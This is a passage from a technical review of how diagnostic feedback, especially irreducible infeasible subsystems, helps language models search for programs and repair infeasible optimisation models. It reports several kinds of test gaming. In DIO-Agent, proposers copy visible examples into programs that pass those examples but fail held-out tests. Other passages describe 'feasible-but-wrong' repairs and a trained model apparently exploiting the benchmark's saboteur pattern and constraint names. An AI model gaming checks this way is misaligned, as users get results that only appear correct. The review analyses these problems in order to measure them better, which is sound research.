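| Version | Score on search queries | Score on held-out queries |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 0.416 | 0.358 |
| With separate metrics | 0.448 | 0.382 |
| With separate metrics and edit records | 0.454 | 0.403 |

Showing the metrics separately gave about half of the gain on held-out queries, and the edit records gave the rest. The evidence for the records is weaker, because they added only 0.006 on the queries used in the search, and on one of the three datasets the version without them did better on held-out queries (0.635 against 0.613). With three runs per dataset, differences of this size could be due to chance.

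On circle packing, the method did about as well as AdaEvolve, reaching 2.617 against 2.619. Lin and colleagues explain that the task has a single score, so the records add little to the changes in score that AdaEvolve already shows. This result doesn't count against per-constraint reports, because the checker could have supplied total overlap and boundary violations as separate metrics. A record might then have shown that a change to the placement function cut the overlap but also reduced the radii. On a signal-processing task, where removing more noise makes a filter slower to follow real changes, the method averaged 0.698 and AdaEvolve 0.651. Much of that gap comes from one AdaEvolve run that scored 0.521.

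### Passing failed cases to later attempts

When the checker tests a program on examples, a failed case plays the role of a named constraint. It is easy to act on, but it also contains the answer, so the proposer can copy it into the program. Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026) designed DIO-Agent, the system in *Agentic Reverse Engineering*, with this risk in mind.

DIO-Agent has to work out a program from example inputs and outputs, without a description of the task. In one task, 4 gives [2, 2], 12 gives [2, 2, 3] and 30 gives [2, 3, 5], and the rule is to list the prime factors. A program that stores the visible examples in a table passes all of them but fails on 9.

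The system sorts the examples from easy to hard and reveals them in stages, starting each stage from the previous stage's best program. It tests every program on the current examples and on a sample of earlier ones, to catch edits that break what used to work. It attaches a few wrong outputs or error messages to the program and includes them in the prompts for that program's descendants, along with failures inherited from its ancestors. The prompt also includes instructions to try simple changes before complex ones and not to use tables of stored answers.

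Selection uses the score

S(p) = accuracy − 0.1 × complexity − 0.1 × memorisation,

where the memorisation term measures, for instance, how much of the visible examples appears in the code. If that term runs from 0 to 1, its penalty is at most 0.1. When all eight visible examples are in play, each is worth 0.125 of accuracy, so memorising one more of them still pays. The penalty mainly decides between programs that pass the same number.

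Using the same language model, DIO-Agent averaged 58.6% on 125 tasks, compared with 47.3% for AlphaEvolve and 49.6% for CodeEvolve, another evolutionary system. Without the failed cases in the prompt, DIO-Agent's average fell to 54.6%. The percentages correspond to only three fewer tasks solved among the 115 that don't involve images, two of them in geometry, and the average gives the 18 geometry tasks as much weight as the 62 basic ones. Removing the staged examples lowered the average more, to 51.3%.

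DIO-Agent's programs contained 14.0% of the prompt's example cases, compared with 27.3% for AlphaEvolve's. Dong and colleagues didn't test the memorisation penalty on its own, so the difference may be due as much to the prompt's instructions or to the staging. Copying remained a problem. Of 42 runs that failed the held-out tests, 36 had passed every visible example, and the programs from those 36 averaged 834 characters, compared with 250 for successful programs.

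## Naming a set of constraints that cannot all hold

A per-constraint report describes one candidate answer. When the proposer's program defines an infeasible model, the solver returns no answer, so the checker would have to make one up, and the report would depend on which one it chose. For example, the miswritten factory model requires at least 60, 50 and 0 units under a ceiling of 100. The plan (60, 50, 0) is 10 over the ceiling, (50, 50, 0) is 10 short on the first product, (60, 40, 0) is 10 short on the second, and (55, 45, 0) is 5 short on both. All four plans have a total violation of 10, so none is a more natural choice.

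Each of these reports is partly useful. The constraints that a plan satisfies can all hold together, so every conflict must include at least one constraint that the plan violates. But the report leaves out the rest of the conflict. On its own, "total output is 10 over the limit" doesn't show the proposer that the conflict also involves the second minimum, which is where the error is.

A list of violations can also be far too long. The test model cplex1 becomes feasible if one particular constraint is removed, but 211 constraints were violated at the point where the solver MINOS stopped searching for a feasible answer (Chinneck, 2007, *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization*).

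An irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS), as a minimal set of conflicting constraints and bounds, doesn't depend on a choice of plan.

### Adding constraints up to a contradiction

A solver can use Farkas' lemma to prove that a set of linear constraints is infeasible. It can't do this by trying every plan, because there are infinitely many. The lemma states that either some plan satisfies all the constraints, or we can multiply the constraints by nonnegative numbers and add them so that every variable cancels and a false inequality between numbers remains, but not both. In symbols, if the constraints are Ax ≤ b, either some x satisfies them or there are multipliers y ≥ 0 with yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0.

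To apply this to the factory, we write every constraint with a ≤ sign:

- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 100
- −x₁ ≤ −60
- −x₂ ≤ −50
- −x₃ ≤ 0

With a multiplier of 1 for each line, the left sides cancel and the sum is

0 ≤ 100 − 60 − 50 − 0 = −10.

Any plan that satisfied all four lines would also satisfy their sum. The sum is false, so no such plan exists.

The sum is a contradiction only if it includes all four lines. Without the last one it becomes x₃ ≤ −10, which holds when x₃ = −10. Gleeson and Ryan generalized this link between multipliers and conflicts in 1990, as Chen, Constante-Flores and Li (2023) explain in *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models*. If we scale the multipliers so that the contradiction is 0 ≤ c with c ≤ −1, the valid choices of multipliers form a polyhedron, and the nonzero multipliers at each corner mark the members of one IIS. The factory's polyhedron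 has only one corner, where all four multipliers are equal, so the model has only one IIS.

Gurobi provides the multipliers for linear models. According to Gurobi's *FarkasDual*, they combine the constraints into an inequality that is impossible within the variables' bounds. If the third minimum is such a bound, the combined inequality for the factory is x₃ ≤ −10, which contradicts x₃ ≥ 0. A checker could translate this into a line such as "the minimums add up to 110, but the ceiling is 100", which would also show the proposer the size of the conflict.

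### Removing constraints one at a time

The deletion filter finds an IIS by running the solver repeatedly. Each time, it drops one constraint and tests whether the others can all hold. If they still can't, the dropped constraint isn't necessary for the conflict, and the filter leaves it out for good. If they can, the filter puts the constraint back.

Suppose the miswritten model also has a constraint, unrelated to the conflict, that limits the first product to 80 units. The filter would run as follows.

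| Constraint dropped | Can the others all hold? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 80 | No | Left out for good |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 100 | Yes, with (60, 50, 0) | Put back |
| x₁ ≥ 60 | Yes, with (50, 50, 0) | Put back |
| x₂ ≥ 50 | Yes, with (60, 40, 0) | Put back |
| x₃ ≥ 0 | Yes, with (60, 50, −10) | Put back |

The four constraints that remain are the IIS. The filter needs only one pass because it puts a constraint back only if the others can all hold together without it, and they still can after the filter removes more of them.

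The last row is the minimum that Ao and colleagues left out of their printed list, possibly because their model contains that limit twice. Their code adds the third minimum as a named constraint, and Gurobi automatically gives every variable a lower bound of 0. This creates two IISs, one with the named constraint and one with the automatic bound. A deletion filter would remove whichever copy it tested first. The benchmark records each IIS as a list of constraint names, so if the solver returned the IIS with the automatic bound, the list would have only three entries.

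The same gap affects harder cases in the benchmark. In one example of what Ao and colleagues call an "IIS-incomplete" error, a variable's lower bound is 80 while a constraint limits the sum of two variables to 50. The recorded list includes the constraint but not the bound, although the bound is the mistake. A checker can avoid this by reading the bounds as well. For example, the solver described in SAS's *Irreducible Infeasible Set* marks each variable whose lower or upper bound belongs to the IIS.

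### Building up a conflict, or stretching it

The additive method works in the opposite direction, starting with an empty set and adding constraints until they conflict. The last one added must belong to an IIS, because the set was feasible without it. The method keeps that constraint, clears the rest and repeats until the constraints it has kept conflict on their own.

With the five constraints in the order of the table, the additive method finds the third minimum, then the second, then the first, and finally the ceiling. This takes 18 tests, including a test of the kept constraints after each round, while the deletion filter needs five. The additive method needs fewer tests if the model is large and the conflict comes early. If the model had 1,000 constraints and the four members of the IIS came first, the deletion filter would need 1,000 tests and the additive method 14. A combined method,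 which adds constraints until the first conflict and then applies the deletion filter to that smaller set, would need eight.

The elastic filter lets each constraint stretch by giving it an extra variable e ≥ 0, so that x₂ ≥ 50 becomes x₂ + e ≥ 50. The solver minimises the sum of these variables. The filter then makes every constraint that stretched rigid again and reruns the solver. In the factory example, the first run might stretch the second minimum by 10, the second run the ceiling, and the third and fourth runs the first and third minimums. On the fifth run all four are rigid, so the model is infeasible and the filter stops. The limit of 80 never stretches because stretching it wouldn't help satisfy the other constraints.

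Each successful run stretches at least one member of every IIS, so the number of successful runs can't exceed the size of the smallest IIS, even if the model has thousands of constraints. But the rigid set may also contain parts of other, larger conflicts, so the deletion filter must then remove the extra constraints.

These methods call the solver many times, but they usually need little computation for linear models. Each test differs only slightly from the one before, so the solver can start from its previous result. Chinneck reports that isolating an IIS usually takes a small fraction of the time the solver needed to detect the infeasibility. SAS saves more time by first discarding many constraints that the initial solve shows to be unnecessary, although Chinneck notes that this tends to produce larger IISs.

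Solver support for this is old and widespread. CPLEX has had an IIS finder since 1994, and in a 2003 survey that Chinneck cites, 27 of 44 solvers and modelling systems could analyse infeasible models. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* describes the IIS finder that the open-source solver SCIP gained in November 2025. The finder uses the additive and deletion methods, works on any model type SCIP can solve, and lets users add their own search methods.

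### Why integer models are harder

Many planning problems involve whole numbers, such as a number of trucks or a yes-or-no decision. Farkas' lemma doesn't cover them. An example in PySCIPOpt's *Irreducible Infeasible Subsystems (IIS)*, part of the documentation for SCIP's Python interface, shows the difficulty. It has three variables, each of which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

- c1: x₁ + x₂ = 1
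- c2: x₂ + x₃ = 1
- c3: x₁ + x₃ = 1
- c4: x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 0

The constraints c1, c2 and c3 already conflict. Adding them gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) = 3, so the variables must sum to 1.5, which is impossible for whole numbers. But if fractions were allowed, setting every variable to ½ would satisfy all three constraints, so no choice of multipliers can produce a contradiction.

Solvers therefore fall back on methods such as the deletion filter, where each test is an integer problem that may need a long search. Some tests may never finish. When that happens, Chinneck suggests keeping the constraint being tested and labelling it "dubious". The resulting set is still infeasible but might not be irreducible.

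Klotz, Rothberg and Zinchenko (2020), in *What's New in the Gurobi Infeasibility Finder*, report that version 9.1 of Gurobi nearly halved the average time to find an IIS on 222 models and was 5.7 times faster on the 76 that took more than 100 seconds. Large IISs were still slow to find because the solver had to solve a separate integer problem to confirm each member.

Finding an irreducible infeasible set (IIS) may take too long for a search that evaluates thousands of programs. SCIP can return an infeasible set without checking that it is irreducible, which may be faster. For large integer models, Gurobi recommends a feasibility relaxation that loosens as few constraints as possible, because it takes less computation than finding an IIS.

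Many solvers for nonlinear models can't prove infeasibility, so a feasible point may exist even when the solver finds none. Chinneck calls the output of a deletion filter used with such a solver a "minimal intractable subsystem", meaning a minimal set of constraints that the solver failed to satisfy with the given settings and starting point. A message to the proposer should distinguish this failure from proven infeasibility, since a better starting point might be enough to find a feasible solution.

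### Several conflict sets in one model

The PySCIPOpt example also shows that an IIS need not be the smallest one. If we treat the variable bounds as fixed and count only the constraints, the model has four minimal conflicts. Three pair c4 with one other constraint. For instance, c2 and c4 together require x₁ ≤ −1, which violates its lower bound of 0. The fourth consists of c1, c2 and c3. It is larger than the others, but it is still minimal because removing any one of its constraints leaves two that can both hold.

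In SCIP's log for this example, the IIS contains two constraints and six variable bounds. Those six are all the bounds in the model, but a conflict between two of these constraints needs only one. SCIP has a setting that removes constraints but not bounds, so a checker may have to trim the bounds itself to keep its message short.

Ao and colleagues say the Gurobi setting they use, method 1, produces the smallest possible IIS. But according to Gurobi's *IISMethod*, method 1 "can produce a smaller IIS" than method 0, which does not guarantee the smallest one. In *Minimal constraints needed to prove the contradiction*, a Gurobi user, Saška, got eight constraints with method 1 even though there was a conflict with only five.

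Repairing one IIS may not make a model feasible if the model has several. Klotz and colleagues give the example of the constraints x = 1, x = 2 and x = 3, in which every pair is an IIS. Changing x = 2 to x = 1 resolves the conflict between the first two constraints, but x = 1 and x = 3 still can't both hold. A new conflict therefore isn't evidence that the proposer's last repair was wrong.

Some IISs are too long to read line by line. One of Chinneck's examples, from a network model, has 22 equations and five variable bounds. Adding the equations cancels all but five variables. The resulting equation requires four flows to total at least 60,342, but their upper limits total only 53,886. Klotz and colleagues also advise summing groups of constraints in a large IIS. For a language model, the summed equation would be much better feedback than the 27 separate lines, provided the message also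 listed the constraints that were summed.

### Measuring the conflict

The sum from Farkas' lemma also shows why the factory model needs 10 units of loosening, the figure that a feasibility relaxation reports. Let e₁ be the amount by which we raise the factory's ceiling, and e₂, e₃ and e₄ the amounts by which we lower the three minimums. The sum of the four constraints then becomes

0 ≤ −10 + e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄,

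so the total loosening must be at least 10. Any way of dividing 10 units among the four constraints is enough to make the model feasible.

The solver needs a rule for choosing among these divisions. Gurobi's *Infeasibility Analysis* describes three measures that the solver can minimise. With equal weights, they give the following results for the factory.

| Measure to minimise | Result |
|---|---|
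| Sum of the amounts | 10 units in total, divided in any way |
| Sum of their squares | 2.5 units each, for a ceiling of 102.5 and minimums of 57.5, 47.5 and −2.5 |
| Number of constraints loosened | One constraint, by at least 10 units |

Minimising the squares changes all four numbers, although three were correct, and allows a negative output. The user can prevent a negative output by keeping the third minimum fixed.

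Weights can also determine which constraint is loosened. Suppose we minimise the weighted sum, with a weight of 1 per unit for the second minimum and 2 for everything else. The solver then takes all 10 units off the second minimum, which is the intended repair. If the ceiling has the lowest weight instead, the solver raises it to 110. Both calculations are exact, but this method finds the real error only if whoever sets the weights already suspects the right number.

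Gurobi can also use the original objective to choose among the relaxations with the smallest total. Each unit costs 1, so lowering a minimum gives a plan that costs 100, and raising the ceiling gives one that costs 110. The solver would therefore lower a minimum, regardless of which constraint is wrong. A checker that runs any of these calculations should work on a copy of the model, because Gurobi's relaxation functions overwrite their input.

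### Three repairs for the same conflict

The IIS and the relaxation narrow the search for a repair, but several repairs can still resolve the conflict. The table lists three for the factory.

| Repair | Only feasible plan | Cost | Effect on the real problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the ceiling to 110 | (60, 50, 0) | 110 | The plan exceeds the factory's capacity by 10 |
| Cut the first minimum to 50 | (50, 50, 0) | 100 | The first product is 10 units short |
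| Cut the second minimum to 40 | (60, 40, 0) | 100 | None, as this restores the intended problem |

The solver returns "optimal" for all three. The first two are feasible-but-wrong repairs, which make a model solvable but stop it from representing the intended problem. Comparing costs would reveal the mistake of raising the ceiling but not that of lowering the first minimum, because the plan with the lower minimum costs the same as the correct one.

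The IIS gives no reason to prefer the third repair, because its members are equally necessary to the conflict and their multipliers are all 1. In Ao and colleagues' worked example, a trained model picks the second minimum on the grounds that it is "over-restrictive". That reason applies at least as well to the first minimum, which is higher. Only the original requirement, that customers need 40 units of the second product, can show which repair is right. A message that contains the IIS should therefore include the problem description, and ideally identify the sentence in it that each constraint is meant to express.

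### OptiChat and the first explanations by language models

Algorithms can isolate a conflict, but explaining it takes knowledge of the subject. A 1997 paper, *Finding a Useful Subset of Constraints for Analysis*, left the explanation to "humans or artificially intelligent assistants". In 2023, Chen, Constante-Flores and Li at Purdue University built a chatbot called OptiChat, an early attempt to have a language model explain conflicts. It combined GPT-4 with Gurobi and worked on models written in Pyomo, a Python-based modelling language.

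OptiChat extracts the names of the parameters and constraints from the code and includes them in the prompt, which made GPT-4 less likely to confuse them. Gurobi then computes an IIS and returns its constraints with numbers filled in. OptiChat translates these back into symbols, for example replacing the number 50 with the name of a demand parameter. GPT-4 uses the symbolic constraints to explain the conflict in ordinary language.

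Next, GPT-4 recommends parameters to change, using a prompt with examples of what can change in practice. A company can expand a storage tank, for example, but can't add hours to the day. If the user agrees, the solver runs a feasibility relaxation in which only the chosen parameters may change, and OptiChat reports the smallest change that makes the model feasible. OptiChat advises against changing the coefficients that multiply variables, because they often describe fixed physical properties and because changing them makes the relaxation much harder to solve.

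For the factory, a user who could only expand capacity would get a capacity of 110 as the answer, and one who could only renegotiate the second order would get an order of 40. The IIS doesn't show which numbers may change, so the user supplies that information. An automatic search has no user to ask in each round, so the proposer must infer it from the problem description.

Chen and colleagues had 15 people repair infeasible models with the chatbot OptiChat. The eight without experience reported success in 88% of cases, and the seven with experience in about 97%. These figures suggest that the explanations were usable, but there is no success rate for the same people without OptiChat, so its contribution is unclear.

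*OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence on the value of the solver tools. It tested an expanded version of the system on 24 optimization models, with questions such as how far production capacity must rise to make a plan possible. GPT-4.1 and o3, two OpenAI models, each selected the right built-in function and the right parameters to relax for 89.7% of the questions about infeasibility. When they had to write the diagnostic code themselves, GPT-4.1 answered none of these questions correctly and o3 answered 33.3%.

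Naming was a large part of the difficulty for GPT-4.1, the weaker language model. Without hints about the exact names and indices of the optimization model's components, it fell to 41.0%, while o3 still reached 87.2%. Newer language models may need less help with the names and the code. The task was also easier than the one in a search loop, because the user's question often specified which quantity to change and the language model only had to set up the right calculation.

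## How well models repair infeasible formulations with conflict sets

ORLoopBench, the source of the factory example, measures how often language models can repair an infeasible formulation when they receive an IIS after every attempt and have no user to consult.

### Breaking a working model

Ao and colleagues start with a linear optimisation model that has a solution and run a program, the "saboteur", that breaks it. It may reverse an inequality (turning "at least 10 units" into "at most 10 units"), multiply a constraint's coefficients by ten, inflate a demand, or add a requirement that contradicts an existing one. They then use Gurobi to confirm that the original model is solvable, that the broken one isn't, that the IIS includes the constraint the saboteur targeted, and that the intended fix works. The test set has 450 of these problems, 50 for each of nine error types. They are small,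 with about ten constraints in a typical model and four in a typical IIS.

If the saboteur changes only one constraint or variable bound, every complete IIS must contain it, because the rest of the model was feasible before the change and still is. The difficulty is in telling the changed member apart from the others.

At each step, the language model receives the updated status and IIS, along with a record of its earlier actions, and takes one action. It can request the IIS, the slack in each constraint (the distance from its limit) or the state of the variable bounds. To make a repair, it can loosen a constraint's limit, drop the constraint or rewrite it. An episode can last up to 50 steps, including requests for information.

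### What counts as a repair

The main measure is recovery within five steps, which the main text defines as the share of problems that reach the status "optimal" within that limit. An appendix also requires the optimal value to be within 5% of the original model's. A repair that shifts the value by 5% to 20% counts only towards a looser overall recovery rate, and one that shifts it further counts as a failure.

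This condition catches some feasible-but-wrong repairs, such as raising the factory's ceiling to 110, but not those that leave the cost unchanged, such as cutting the first minimum to 50.

A second measure, diagnostic accuracy, is the share of the true conflict that the language model names:

DA = |D ∩ I| / |I|,

where D is the set of constraints it blames and I is the true conflict set. Blaming extra constraints doesn't lower the score.

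### Results on small models

Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, performed best in the main comparison. Ao and colleagues first trained it on 696 successful repairs by three other language models, then used reinforcement learning, with half of the reward depending on whether Gurobi could solve the repaired optimization model. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B, another open model of that size, recovered 97.3% of the linear problems within five steps after the same training. The table compares Qwen3-8B with commercial language models. Its last column covers optimization models with whole-number variables, for which Ao and colleagues also trained a separate version.

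| Language model | Linear, within 5 steps | Linear, within 10 steps | Integer, within 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on linear models | 95.3% | 97.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on integer models | – | – | 87.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4% | 96.7% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.7% | 96.2% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.4% | 86.4% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.9% | 90.7% | 66.8% |

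On linear models, the trained model repairs about 13 more of the 450 problems than Claude Sonnet 4.6. With ten steps, the lead shrinks to about two problems, so the training mainly made repairs faster. The lead is much larger on integer models. Newer commercial models would probably do better than the ones in the table.

Some of the trained model's success may come from learning how the saboteur works. For one error type, the saboteur inflates the largest demand. In a transport example of this type, the trained model cuts the largest demand and gives its size as the reason. This rule works well on the benchmark, but the largest order in a real plan isn't especially likely to be a typing error. The rule can't explain much of the lead, though, because Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 96% of these problems without this training, compared with 92% for the trained model.

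Constraint names can also reveal which constraint to repair. In early tests, language models scored 15% higher by targeting constraints with "key" or "target" in their names. Ao and colleagues then used random names for three of the nine error types. The trained model still recovered at least 90% of the problems of each type, so it doesn't depend on hints in the names.

### Why an incomplete diagnosis can be enough

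The trained model repaired 95.3% of the problems within five steps, but its diagnostic accuracy was only 62.4%. Loosening any one member of an IIS far enough resolves that conflict, so a language model needs to identify only one constraint to make a repair. High recovery with low diagnostic accuracy therefore doesn't require luck, although Ao and colleagues describe it as "lucky". In the factory example, the trained model makes the intended repair after naming only the second minimum, but scores 33% because the recorded list has three constraints. A language model that copied out the whole list would score 100% without working out what was wrong.

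Diagnostic accuracy and recovery can also diverge for other language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a diagnostic accuracy of 19.2% and recovered 70.7% of the problems within five steps, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a higher accuracy, 46.8%, but recovered only 31.6%. In a separate test on 200 problems, Ao and colleagues added three solved cases with their full reasoning to the prompt. Recovery rose from 83.0% to 93.5%, but diagnostic accuracy fell from 80.0% to 51.8%. They attribute this to the language model copying the reasoning in the examples. Diagnostic accuracy is therefore a better measure of how much of the conflict a language model lists than of how well it understands the fault.

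### Hidden and cascading conflicts

The 26 language models in the main comparison recovered least often from hidden dependencies (48% on average within five steps) and cascading conflicts (53%).

In a cascading conflict, the first repair reveals a second conflict that the first IIS didn't include. Ao and colleagues examined 100 failures of the trained model and found that 42 followed this pattern, mostly on other error types with large IISs. In another 22, the model changed the wrong constraint, and in 18 it loosened a constraint by too little, for instance by 5 when it needed 10. Ao and colleagues suggest that the language model could pick the constraint and an optimiser could then compute the smallest valid change, much as a feasibility relaxation does.

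Ao and colleagues describe a hidden dependency as a case where the IIS shows a symptom and the root cause lies elsewhere. In their account, the saboteur lowers a variable's upper bound from 100 to 40, which makes another constraint impossible to satisfy. The bound and that constraint both belong to the IIS, but the log omits the bound because it lists only constraints. The code they print for this error type, however, would produce a log that includes the faulty constraint. It requires aux = x + y, aux ≥ 200 and x + y ≤ 100. All three are necessary for the conflict, so the faulty one, aux ≥ 200, must be in the IIS.

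Models can often repair a problem even when the conflict set omits a bound. Average recovery was 82% on the "IIS-incomplete" errors, which have this same gap. GPT-4.1 recovered all of those problems but only 16% of the hidden dependencies. The bound is still visible in the code, and hidden dependencies may be harder because the proposer has to trace the fault through another variable. The models must have recovered the IIS-incomplete problems by editing a constraint, because none of the listed repair actions can change a bound.

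### Repairing supply-chain models

*OptiRepair* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026) uses a similar task with much larger optimization models. Each model is for planning orders and stock over 12 to 24 periods in a supply chain of two to five stages, from a retailer back to a factory. The average model has 162 constraints, and the average IIS has about 12.

In the feasibility phase, a language model has up to 20 steps to make the formulation solvable. Any change that does this counts as a success, even dropping a constraint the business needs. A later phase checks whether the resulting plan makes operational sense. On 284 test problems, 22 off-the-shelf language models, most of them commercial, succeeded 27.6% of the time on average. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 53.9%. Two 8-billion-parameter models that Ao and colleagues trained on other problems with the same error types each reached 97.2%.

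The average of 27.6% overstates the off-the-shelf models' success, because 30 of the 284 problems are solvable from the start and contain only a wrong cost. If all 30 count as successes, the average on the other 254 is about 19%. Claude Opus 4.5 restored 33.5% of the formulations when it handled both phases, but between 51% and 56% when a trained model handled the second phase. The paper doesn't explain why changing the second phase affects the first so much.

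The next table breaks the results down by error type. It gives the share of problems where the repaired model was solvable and also passed the operational checks, since the paper doesn't report feasibility alone by type.

| Error | Contents of the IIS | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Trained Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible stock level | One inventory constraint with an impossible target | 73.3% | 63.3% | 96.7% |
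| Minimum orders above the supply | Several minimum-order constraints and the supply cap | 57.1% | 57.1% | 96.4% |
| Capacity far below demand | Capacity constraints for several periods and inventory constraints | 38.7% | 6.5% | 61.3% |
| Orders forced to grow along the chain | Several forced-order constraints and the supply cap | 7.1% | 60.7% | 89.3% |
| Inflated demand | Several demand constraints and capacity bounds | 7.4% | 0.0% | 85.2% |
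| Wrong time index | Several demand constraints | 6.7% | 23.3% | 86.7% |

Off-the-shelf models did best when the IIS pointed to a single constraint with an impossible target. They did badly on inflated demand, where the saboteur adds three to six times the average demand to the orders that one stage passes to the next. The stages further back then lack the capacity to fill them. Raising capacity is an obvious response, but the shortage is only a symptom of the error. When the error is a wrong time index, the demand constraints refer to orders from the wrong period, and the saboteur also inflates the demand.

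Even the IISs that Ao and colleagues call misleading must contain at least one constraint that the saboteur altered, because the unaltered constraints can all hold together. The altered constraint is hard to spot partly because the sample message lists constraints only by name, such as "demand_balance_e1_t1", but shows bounds with their values, such as "x_e1_t1 <= 20". The proposer gets the capacity figure in the message but has to look for the inflated demand in the code. If average demand is 100, a line such as "stage 2 demand = stage 1 orders + 400" would make the error much easier to find.

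The contents of the IIS don't explain all the differences. When the saboteur forced orders to grow along the chain, the IIS included the added constraints, yet GPT-5.2 solved only 7.1% of these problems. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, solved 40.7% of the problems with inflated demand but none of those with excessive minimum orders. Each error type has only 24 to 31 test problems, so one problem changes the solve rate by three or four percentage points.

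The available actions also limit the repairs. A language model can loosen or drop a constraint or change its constant, but it can't change the constraint's terms. It can therefore remove the extra demand caused by a wrong time index but can't correct the index.

Adding supply-chain advice to the prompt raised Claude Opus 4.5's combined success rate from 30.3% to 37.7% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 42.2% to 18.1%.

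### Comparisons with a bare "infeasible"

Neither ORLoopBench nor OptiRepair can show how much the IIS helps, because every language model in both studies receives one. All three of ORLoopBench's prompt templates include it, as does OptiRepair's message at each step. Neither study's appendices report a comparison group that was told only "infeasible". The differences between trained and untrained models show that training improves repair when an IIS is available, but not how well either group would do without one.

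ORLoopBench includes a test that prompts language models to reason step by step. GPT-5.2 recovered 38.5% of 200 problems within five steps and o4-mini 41.2%, compared with 81.8% and 86.2% in the main test. Ao and colleagues say this prompt produces a single chain of reasoning with no return to the solver. But they also report averages of about six or seven steps per problem, so it is unclear how much feedback the models received. At most, the results are evidence that repeated feedback helps, not that the IIS in particular does.

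No published study appears to compare an IIS with a bare "infeasible" as feedback for linear or integer optimisation models. In *From Errors to Proofs*, Sarkar (2026) made a similar comparison in answer set programming, a language for stating choices and forbidden combinations. When the solver finds no solution, a deletion filter extracts a minimal unsatisfiable core, the counterpart of an IIS. One group of runs received the core, and the other only the solver's message. Both groups used the same language models and allowed up to three repairs.

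In one case, the task was to schedule six workers over five days. The seven constraints in the conflict set were the staffing requirement for the last day and the limits on each worker's shifts. The language model had made the staffing requirement stricter than the problem description did, and it corrected this in one attempt.

The benefit of the core depended on the language model. Gemma 4 31B ended with a correct result on 89.6% of 77 problems with the core and 88.3% with the solver's message, a difference of one problem. With a weaker model, the core mainly helped on the benchmark's 14 problems that have no solution. Given only the solver's message, that model tended to keep editing until the solver returned an answer, and it produced a false solution for 79% of these problems (about 11). With the core, it did so for 7% (one).

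Sarkar attributes the difference to the core, but the instructions differed too. Only the prompt with the core included an instruction to leave the program unchanged if all the listed constraints matched the problem description. Some of the improvement may therefore come from explicit permission to conclude that the problem has no solution. A third group with that instruction but no core would separate the two effects. *ORPilot* proposes using a classifier before any retry to judge whether the error is in the formulation or the problem itself is infeasible.

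Other recent experiments support specific feedback in general, but they don't isolate the effect of conflict sets. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) tested two ways of repairing optimisation models. Repairs that used evidence about the fault rescued 11 of 40 cases, while generic repairs rescued 3. Both methods received the same solver feedback and the same number of attempts, but the evidence also restricted which parts of the optimisation model could change.

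In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) remove blocks of requirements from infeasible constraint models to find which requirements conflict. Across five benchmarks, their system was on average 8.7 percentage points more accurate than one in which the language model reviewed its own work. That average also covers logic and planning problems, and it reflects the whole system, which includes many other checks and a rule for rejecting bad rewrites.

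*Agentic Repair of Gurobi Optimization Models via Tool Use*, an anonymous submission, switched a set of diagnostic tools on and off and found that they had almost no effect on repair. The tools didn't include an IIS, so this result isn't evidence against conflict sets.

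## Experiments comparing a bare score with fuller diagnostics

Researchers can measure what diagnostics add by running the same search twice, once with full diagnostics and once with only a score. The language model, checker and budget should stay the same. Several groups ran such tests in 2025 and 2026, and in most of the tests fuller feedback led to better programs. But the versions they compared usually differed in other ways besides the detail of the feedback, and only some groups repeated their runs often enough to rule out chance.

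### Circle packing, kernels and prompts

Agrawal and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on three tasks. The proposer had to write a program that packs 26 circles into a square, write kernels (small programs that run on a graphics processor), or write a prompt for a dataset called Facility Support Analysis. The standard of comparison for the kernels was PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. On each task, one version of the search received only the overall score, while the other also received diagnostics, whose content varied a lot between tasks.

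| Task | Diagnostics added to the score | Measure | Score only | With diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | Positions, radii, overlaps, boundary violations, a picture | Share of the best result | 93.96% | 100% |
| Kernels, searched separately | Compiler errors, wrong and right outputs, documentation, speed relative to PyTorch | Share at least 1.1 times as fast as PyTorch | 12.9% | 32.3% |
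| | | Average speed-up | 1.15 | 4.11 |
| Kernels, searched together | The same | Share at least 1.1 times as fast | 0% | 40% |
| | | Average speed-up | 1.03 | 1.15 |
| Prompt | A separate score for each aspect of the answer | Trials needed to reach a validation score of 0.80 | About 600 | About 100 |
| | | Final test score | 82.5 | 86.32 |

Of these experiments, circle packing comes closest to testing per-constraint reports. The best packing had radii summing to 2.636, and the score-only search reached 93.96% of that, or about 2.477. The gap is large for a problem where rival systems' results differ in the third decimal place, but it may reflect slower progress rather than a lower limit on what the search can reach. In a separate comparison by Agrawal and colleagues, OpenEvolve reached only 2.458 with a budget of 100 evaluations but 2.631 with 200, so the score-only search might also have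 closed most of the gap with more time.

For the kernels, the number of successes is more informative than the average speed-up, because a few extreme results could have raised the average with diagnostics. The task has 31 kernels, so the percentages for separate searches correspond to 4 successes with the score alone and 10 with diagnostics. The other 21 kernels in the diagnostics group were less than 1.1 times as fast as PyTorch, so the 10 successes must have averaged more than 10 times PyTorch's speed for the overall average to be 4.11.

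The kernel diagnostics also included excerpts from the documentation for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming graphics processors. The documentation describes how the language works, not what a particular program got wrong, so both versions of the search could have received it. Because only one did, it is unclear how many of the six extra successes came from the excerpts and how many from the error messages. The compiler errors are diagnostics, since they can show the proposer which line to fix and a low score can't, but they are unlike a list of violations. The experiment is therefore better evidence for passing on compiler errors than for reporting the size of each violation.

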